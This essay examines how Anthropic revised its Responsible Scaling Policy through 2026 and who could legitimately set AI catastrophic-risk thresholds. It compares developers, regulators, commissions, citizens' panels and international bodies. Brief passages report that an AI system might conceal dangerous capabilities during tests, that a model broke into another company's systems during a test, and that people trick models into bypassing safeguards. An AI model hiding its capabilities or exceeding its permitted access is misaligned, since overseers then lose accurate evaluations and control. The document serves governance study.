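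A new way of measuring can move a number even if nobody revises the rule. A new pay survey raised the target for the UK minimum wage, more detailed household surveys in West Africa pushed up the World Bank's poverty line, and a new health questionnaire changed which medicines pass NICE's test. AI developers can have the same effect by changing their tests. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The reason is practical, but the change lets Anthropic make a threshold easier or harder to cross without revising the policy.

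### What Anthropic's earlier policy promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters to block dangerous content and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them once it knew more about future models.

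Anthropic would pause if a model was going to reach a level before its safeguards were ready. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

The company had already loosened parts of the policy by then. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and extended the maximum gap between rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter deadline had left staff too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this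 was more likely to happen through people tricking the model into bypassing them than through theft. Both explanations are plausible, but the second change made a standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It separated the safeguards Anthropic will provide regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

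One reason was the "zone of ambiguity" in Anthropic's test results, which had given the company little evidence with which to persuade other companies and governments. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had come to prioritise competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that the higher levels required. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on how to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. RAND described its strictest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible".

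Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Such a policy would also have misled outsiders by looking stricter than it was.

Anthropic still commits, whatever other companies do, to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's blog, that security good enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

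The new policy adds two kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which can cover unreleased models and explains why the company thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

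The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

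The timing looks bad, though there is evidence that Anthropic was not simply avoiding the requirement. It had already promised to report on the same danger for all its more capable future models, and published such a report for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, as saying that in January 2025 many staff could see early discussion of a similar rewrite.

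### The amendments of 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | The AI research threshold refers to twice the progress, not twice the productivity of researchers | Rules out the easier reading |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | More oversight |
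| 3.3 (26 May) | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Stricter in one way, looser in another |
| 3.4 (8 July) | AI research threshold requires overall progress to speed up; Anthropic must disclose redactions, but can show the full Risk Report to fewer staff | Harder to cross; more openness to the public, less inside the company |

The weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to say whether a rule has become stricter. According to the second part of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May version also covers weapons that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace the rare specialists whom a weapons programme would otherwise need to recruit. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz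 accepts that replacing specialists is the main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

Anthropic changed the AI research threshold twice because readers and staff kept finding cases the wording did not settle. The July wording made the threshold harder to cross, so someone could suspect the company of raising it to keep its own models from crossing it.

Later events count against that suspicion. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the safety document for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had said the model itself did not appear to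 meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already seen.

### What a developer may do if its rivals are careless

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second, much broader version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the American government to regulate. OpenAI's framework contains a similar clause.

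Version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's strict default safeguards, which the company could relax if others were careless, with weaker defaults that it promises to strengthen only in certain situations. The table compares the two approaches. The right-hand column applies to models past the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until its safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
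| All competitors at that level have strong safeguards | Pause until its safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its own | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how good competitors' safeguards are | Pause until its safeguards are ready | No promise to delay unless it is clearly ahead |

Mowshowitz considers the third situation the most likely and complains that the new commitments leave it out. The last row may matter just as much. Anthropic has to wait only if it has "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are safe, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. These clauses let it continue when it is unsure about its competitors, although it has added safeguards when it was unsure whether a model could help to make a biological weapon.

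The case for such clauses is that one developer's restraint may achieve little, and that a careful company that stops may lose its ability to do useful safety research. A promise to wait if rivals do can also encourage cooperation, because it gives those rivals a reason to show that their safeguards are good. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard of a competitor's that it could adopt at a similar cost, although it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so.

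But this kind of cooperation depends on trust. If two developers each promise to wait only if they have strong evidence that the other is safe, and neither can inspect the other's work, both will go ahead even if both would rather have waited. Mowshowitz expects developers to use careless rivals as an all-purpose excuse, and points out that a dangerous model is no safer because someone else has built a worse one.

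Anthropic's rules slightly limit its use of rivals' behavior as a reason to go ahead. If it relies even partly on that reason when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards, and say what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sometimes have to approve the decision too. Even under these rules, a company with a good explanation can still release a dangerous model.

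### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a company rarely knows years in advance which rules will reduce risk, so a rigid commitment can force it to work on the wrong safeguards or to stop when stopping would do no good. He also thinks the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a higher threshold, because admitting that it had could force the company to pause.

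The November filing fits this argument, since Anthropic announced that it had met its most consequential threshold after meeting it no longer required the company to stop. That change made the announcement easier to make but also less important.

Mowshowitz agrees that if a pause made no sense, Anthropic's earlier promise would not make it sensible, and he credits the company with announcing the change before it had to. But critics complain that people had relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, remembers employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Such assurances may have helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI and answer those who wanted stricter regulation. Thomas accepts much of this, and says that the early text and many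 employees' statements made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be.

Anthropic's policy always allowed for revisions, as the company's defenders can point out, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint. No court would have enforced the old promise, so it could constrain Anthropic only if the company lost some trust by breaking it. If everyone accepted each revision without objecting, the policy would not constrain the company at all.

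Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still consider dropping the pause a real loss, because stopping work would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously in a way that a published report can't. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm.

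Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the Risk Reports. They argue that if Anthropic believes companies can't solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more to push for it. Its chief executive set out principles for AI legislation in November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and the company has offered Congress a draft bill.

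The Risk Reports have turned out better than some critics expected. Mowshowitz wrote of the August report that scepticism had been a mistake, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal it could have withheld. The report disclosed, for example, an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The reports also give outsiders specific arguments to criticise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

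### How to tell learning from retreat

Loosening a threshold can be an improvement, because evidence may show that the old one was too strict. Companies that could never loosen a threshold would also have a reason to start with a weak one. Outsiders can judge a change better if the company gives notice, publishes its reasons, keeps a record of the change and needs approval from someone the threshold does not bind.

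Advance notice lets critics object before a change takes effect. British employers learn the new minimum wage months before they have to pay it, but Anthropic can publish a new policy on the day it takes effect. Anthropic did rewrite its policy before reaching the higher levels, which was better than rewriting it just before a release.

Anthropic published detailed reasons for version 3.0, but Williams and Freund found no explanation for why it dropped nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic keeps every version of the policy online and provides marked-up comparisons for all four amendments since February, but lists none for version 3.0, which changed far more than the others. Without a comparison, a summary can be hard to interpret. Anthropic described its April changes as mostly clarifications, but wrote in its changelog that the new wording of the research threshold involved "some substantive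 changes".

Independent approval is the weakest part. The board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes to the policy, so the trustees can't block a looser threshold. Anthropic could let the trustees veto changes that weaken the policy and remain free to strengthen it without their approval. Someone would still have to decide which changes weaken the policy, as the May amendment on weapons shows.

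Mowshowitz argues that a company should need much better reasons to relax a rule when one of its models is about to break it. A waiting period would help. For example, a looser threshold could apply only to models whose training began after the company announced the change. With this waiting period, the threshold that Anthropic removed two weeks after assessing Opus 4.6 would still have applied to any model it was already training.

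## Who can legitimately set an AI risk threshold

Requiring outside approval before a company loosens a threshold leaves open who should give that approval, and the same question arises when the threshold is first set. Developers, regulators, a commission representing opposed interests, a panel of ordinary citizens or an international body could all pick a number. It is harder to say which of them could give people who disagree with the number a reason to accept it.

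### Two tests of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, argued that a decision can gain legitimacy because people had a say in it or because it solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the quality of the process that turns public input into results, including whether officials are open about what they do and answer for their mistakes.

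Schmidt argued that good results can sometimes make up for giving people little say, and vice versa. A good process can't make up for the lack of both, but a corrupt or biased one can discredit an otherwise sound decision. Results are the hardest part to judge for AI catastrophes, because people would expect a year without one under most thresholds, good or bad. The case for a threshold therefore has to rest more on who was heard and how the process ran.

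The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a different test in the 1990s for American health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. They doubted that people would ever agree on principles precise enough to settle such cases, so they asked what would make a refusal fair to the patient. They proposed four conditions. The insurer must publish its reasons, and fair-minded people must be able to see those reasons as relevant. Patients must be able to challenge a decision and get it revised. Someone must also make sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions.

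The table applies these conditions to NICE, which decides which medicines the English health service should buy, and to AI developers' safety frameworks.

| Condition | NICE | AI developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Publishes the reasoning behind each recommendation | Publish thresholds, but seldom the reasons for their levels |
| Relevant reasons | Mainly health gained and lost, though a trade deal set the current limit | Dangers and safeguards, but sometimes also what competitors do |
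| Appeal | Companies and patient groups can appeal | No formal appeal for outsiders |
| Enforcement | Courts can review its decisions | California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework |

The two tests can give different answers. A regulator could meet all four of Daniels and Sabin's conditions without consulting the public. A citizens' panel that voted in secret and gave no reasons would do well on the test of who is heard but fail Daniels and Sabin's first condition.

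### Numbers as a defence against distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps made its cost-benefit calculations increasingly uniform. French state engineers, whose status was more secure, also calculated costs and benefits but left themselves more room for judgement.

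*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that only 23 per cent of Australians trust technology companies to make AI safe. Despite this distrust, most AI developers still write their thresholds in words such as "significantly" rather than numbers. This may be because, on Porter's account, distrust produces numbers only when the people who distrust an institution can make it defend itself. Until recently, few outsiders could make an AI developer justify how much risk it accepts.

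Porter's argument also implies a risk if they succeed. A company or regulator could publish a precise limit to end a debate, and people might trust it because it looks objective. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed seem to have been aware of this risk. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave only moderate support (0.62) to making thresholds numerical or semi-numerical. They gave much stronger support to requiring that thresholds be justified (1.42) and that governments be able to enforce them (1.46).

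### Developers

The company that built an unreleased model knows more about it than anyone else and can act on a warning within days. It can also adopt a strict threshold years before a legislature agrees on one. Lawmakers in California and Europe built on frameworks that companies had already written.

The obvious objection to developers setting thresholds is that they lose money when a threshold stops a release. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest support (1.54) of the 98 statements in the survey. Respondents also worried that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

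Stelling and colleagues looked for anything in the companies' frameworks that might offset this conflict. They scored the 2025 versions of twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median overall score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. Almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent because its framework mentions drawing on research and on information from industry forums, though neither amounts to consulting the public.

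A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median, but none of those competitors has a public consultation practice to copy.

The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company might consult people without saying so, or promise to consult and then not do it. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the finding on consultation depends less on the scorers' judgement than most of the other findings, because anyone can check the twelve frameworks for a passage about it.

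Developers can reply that they can publish better reasons for their thresholds and hire independent auditors without waiting for governments. Auditors would help, and the surveyed experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to companies (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. However, confirming that a model is below a company's threshold does not show that the threshold is in the right place, and auditors are no more entitled than developers to decide how much danger the public should bear.

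### Regulators

A regulator can force a company to comply, and it answers to politicians whom voters can remove. Many people also want governments to do more. In a survey of 1,330 American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. When Noetel and colleagues asked Australians which worried them more, 74 per cent chose too little regulation over too much.

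These polls support giving a regulator more power, but they don't show how much risk it should allow. Elections give little guidance either, because few people vote on the issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all respondents listed AI among their two most important issues. A regulator could set a very lax or very strict limit, and few voters would hold a politician responsible.

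Regulators also depend on developers for much of their evidence, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may press them to relax a threshold. The British government similarly raised NICE's limit to protect exports. Both are good reasons for the experts' mild opposition to letting governments set thresholds alone.

Safety regulators have partly answered such objections by publishing drafts, inviting comments and explaining their choices. A legislature could go further by voting on the upper limit and leaving the regulator to choose the tests. This would give the most important value judgement a democratic basis. Even the strictest federal bill now before Congress would leave that limit to officials.

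The surveyed experts favoured three bands like those of Britain's safety regulator, supporting an upper limit (1.25), a lower line (0.91) and a duty to make risks between the two as low as reasonably practicable (0.90). But they were neutral (0.00) about automatically banning the release of a system that exceeds a risk limit, mainly because they didn't trust the estimates. American nuclear regulators also distrusted risk estimates, so they declined to use their safety goals to license individual plants.

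### A commission of opposed interests

The experts rated a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people highest (1.08). They were neutral about an arrangement between only governments and companies (−0.03). They also rated whose views should inform a threshold.

| Source of input | Average score |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
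| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The ranking partly reflects who answered. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people; 166 took part and 116 finished. Academics were the largest group, about two-thirds of respondents were men, and three in five lived in the United States, Britain or France. Anyone could respond to an online consultation, but only 45 people did. The ranking therefore can't show that the public deserves less influence than the experts.

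The Low Pay Commission's record shows that people with opposed interests can agree on a number if they have to work from the same evidence. An AI commission could let developers explain what a strict threshold would cost, and let people who would bear the risk challenge the developers' assumptions. The survey suggests where the two sides might disagree. Respondents from outside the private sector agreed that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), whereas those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). Private-sector respondents also agreed less strongly that companies should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33). These differences are rough because only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector.

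The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts that setting risk thresholds will require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" among stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle. But the actors it names in that lifecycle are developers, deployers and regulators, so the discussions could leave out everyone who is exposed to the risk but doesn't build, sell or regulate AI.

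It is hard to say who should negotiate with AI developers over a risk threshold. In wage bargaining, workers choose their union's leaders, pay for its staff and can see from their payslips whether it has helped them. An AI-enabled epidemic could hurt almost anyone, including people not yet born, and no organisation represents all of them. Many of the same people would also benefit from AI. Someone with cancer might accept more risk than a healthy neighbour if AI could speed up research enough to produce a treatment in time.

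The people affected by narrower technologies are easier to list. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard that names drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates among those affected by driverless cars. They say it can be unclear who a general-purpose system will affect, and that methods for involving affected people remain limited or little used.

There are at least three ways to fill the seats:

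- **Campaign groups** know the subject and have argued with developers for years. But most of them answer to donors and staff rather than to the people they would represent.
- **Organisations that would deal with the damage**, such as hospitals, public health agencies and banks, have a direct stake and practical knowledge. They would represent people well on epidemics and cyberattacks, but less well on the danger of losing control of an AI system.
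- **An official advocate** would have a legal duty to argue for the people at risk. Many American states already have one for household customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices.

An advocate with its own budget and technical staff seems the most promising option for dangers that almost everyone shares. But the government would have to appoint the advocate, so a government that wanted weak thresholds could choose a weak advocate.

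A commission's members would also have to endorse a number publicly, which is much harder than attending a meeting about one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* drew on two workshops in late 2024 with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, but according to its acknowledgements, participants don't necessarily endorse the recommendations. Such workshops can improve a proposal, but they don't produce a binding agreement.

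Even the Low Pay Commission has only agreed on rates within limits that ministers set. Its record is therefore better evidence that an AI commission could apply a risk limit set by others than that it could choose the limit itself.

### A public panel

Choosing the limit may suit a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected by lottery to study an issue and make recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* calls assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear. Assemblies are slow, but that matters less for this task because it requires careful thought about what people value and doesn't involve diagnosing an urgent technical problem. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a more ambitious assembly, one that reflects humanity's diversity and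 is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Smaller assemblies on AI have already met. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law, with control groups for comparison. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, such as those used to assess people, rather than the most advanced general-purpose models. Both events show that ordinary people will work through AI policy questions, but a list of proposals is easier to agree on than a single limit on catastrophic risk.

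Polls show what members of such a panel might think at the start. Noetel helped to run a survey of 933 Australians with some of the most direct questions:

- 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent.
- Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

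These answers don't imply a single limit. Aviation-level safety would rule out almost any measurable chance of a global catastrophe, but while half refused the 1 per cent risk, the other half accepted it or were unsure. Respondents could ask for aviation-level safety without giving anything up, whereas the question about the 1 per cent risk made them give something up. Support for the ten-year delay is also hard to turn into a limit, because someone can prefer a 0.5 per cent risk to a 5 per cent risk and still find both unacceptable.

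Noetel concludes that experts put the risk from AI at at least 4,000 times that of commercial flight. Since flying kills about 150 people a year, this implies at least 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. The multiple depends on forecasts of events that have never happened, so it is far less certain than it looks. The forecasts are still alarming by the standards of other industries. Forecasters with good records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent. The low end of that range, spread evenly over 75 years, is about 1 in 3,700 a year. Britain's safety regulator considers a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year too high for an accident that kills 50 people at one industrial site.

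Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly observes that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But Americans disagree about whether AI is worth its risks. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35 per cent of 1,000 respondents agreed that the benefits were greater, 37 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Averaging these views would not produce a shared judgement, whereas the members of a panel would at least have to answer one another.

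Some experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues cautioned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This objection is weaker if the panel only decides how much risk is acceptable and specialists turn its answer into tests. Similarly, the British groups that decide what a household needs don't have to calculate the wage that would pay for it.

A more serious problem is that whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. A risk of "2 per cent by 2100" may sound worse than "1 in 3,700 a year", though the two are nearly the same. Organisers could let both developers and their critics brief the members, and give the same task to several panels that have no contact with each other. If the panels chose similar limits, it would be harder to attribute the result to one chairperson or one set of slides. A government could not claim to be following the public's judgement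 if the limits differed by a factor of a thousand.

A panel also can't enforce its decision, and it disbands afterwards. An elected body would therefore have to adopt the limit, and could give public reasons if it chose a different one.

### An international body

Someone in Kenya could die in an epidemic that began with help from a Californian company's model, but Kenyans can't vote in California. Any national procedure, however open, leaves out most of the people at risk. Only an international body could give them a right to be heard. The experts in the survey agreed that countries should harmonise their thresholds (1.14).

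Governments and scientists have made some progress on what AI risk thresholds should cover. Jackson and colleagues trace these efforts from the Seoul ministerial statement to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits on unacceptable risks. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists agreed on five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One rules out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval.

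Scientists from rival powers agreed on a list, which is encouraging, but they left the levels vague. Another of their lines would rule out any system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses". GPT-6 Astra, which has been released, broke into a simulated company network without human help, so it may already have crossed this line. That depends on which losses count as serious, and the scientists didn't name anyone to decide.

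Governments may also refuse to let foreigners inspect their most valuable technology, especially when it has military uses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military risks an important part of AI safety governance but covers only civilian applications. An international body might have to exclude military uses too. It could end up with a limit so loose that no major power would have to change anything.

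International aviation regulation is a partial model for AI. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopts common safety standards, and a country that departs from one is supposed to notify the others. Each country keeps its own regulator and can be stricter. A similar body for AI could publish a minimum standard and show which countries fell short of it, but it would have little power over a country that was willing to accept the publicity. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' assemblies into international AI governance, wants ordinary people to take part in this work too. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance.

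### Where the comparison with older thresholds breaks down

At the Paris summit, specialists from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries disagreed about how much AI could borrow from nuclear power and aviation. According to the OECD's summary, some had doubts about copying those industries' numerical limits, because AI systems keep changing, have caused few incidents to learn from, and serve many purposes. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

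The history of nuclear power shows that regulators can start before they have good data, but not that AI regulators will learn as quickly as nuclear regulators did. The surveyed experts agreed that other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82) and, a little less strongly, that those thresholds could help justify limits on AI risk (0.61). Both views are reasonable if AI regulators borrow how those limits work but treat the numbers themselves with more caution.

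**Learning from results.** Wage-setters get new figures on pay and jobs every year. The figures are hard to interpret, but if a rise turns out to be too large, the next one can be smaller. Someone who sets a limit on catastrophes may learn almost nothing from a quiet decade. Suppose a threshold leaves a yearly chance of catastrophe of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and at first both seem equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the threshold is the more dangerous one is still:

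0.99<sup>10</sup> ÷ (0.99<sup>10</sup> + 0.999<sup>10</sup>) = 48 per cent

It would take about 325 years without an incident to bring this down to 5 per cent, and the technology would be very different long before then.

Regulators can learn more from smaller incidents. OpenAI slowed its training after one of its models broke into another company's systems during a test, although nobody had died. Cyberattacks are common enough for regulators to learn from them, so the comparison with older industries works better for cybersecurity than for engineered epidemics or loss of control. Participants in Paris similarly warned against applying one standard to dangers with such different amounts of evidence.

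A country can correct its policy if it raises the minimum wage too fast, even though workers who lose their jobs may suffer lasting harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would rule out the gradual learning from accidents that made other industries safer. This risk justifies setting the first limit more strictly than the best estimate alone would suggest. It also gives the people at risk a stronger claim to be heard before the limit is set, because an appeal after a catastrophe would come too late.

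The Low Pay Commission gets its pay figures from the official statistics office, so it doesn't have to ask employers. No equivalent exists for an unreleased AI model, so a commission or panel would depend on what the developer chose to show it. The developer could also be wrong, because, as Stelling and colleagues mention, an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. Neither wage-setters nor nuclear inspectors have faced this difficulty. Whoever sets the threshold would therefore need access to the models, or help from a trusted organisation that has access, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

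In 2026 the Low Pay Commission took more than seven months after receiving its remit to make a recommendation, and employers then had several months to prepare. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. A commission on a yearly schedule could have missed both the warning and the release.

The limit on risk doesn't need to change quickly. Britain's upper limits on the risk of death have stood since at least 1992, while the industries they cover have changed a great deal. A panel or legislature could spend a year deciding how many expected deaths to accept, because the answer wouldn't depend on which model came out that month. A technical body would have to revise the tests and pass marks much more often. It would also need the power to delay a release while it checked the developer's evidence, since 27 days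 may not be enough.
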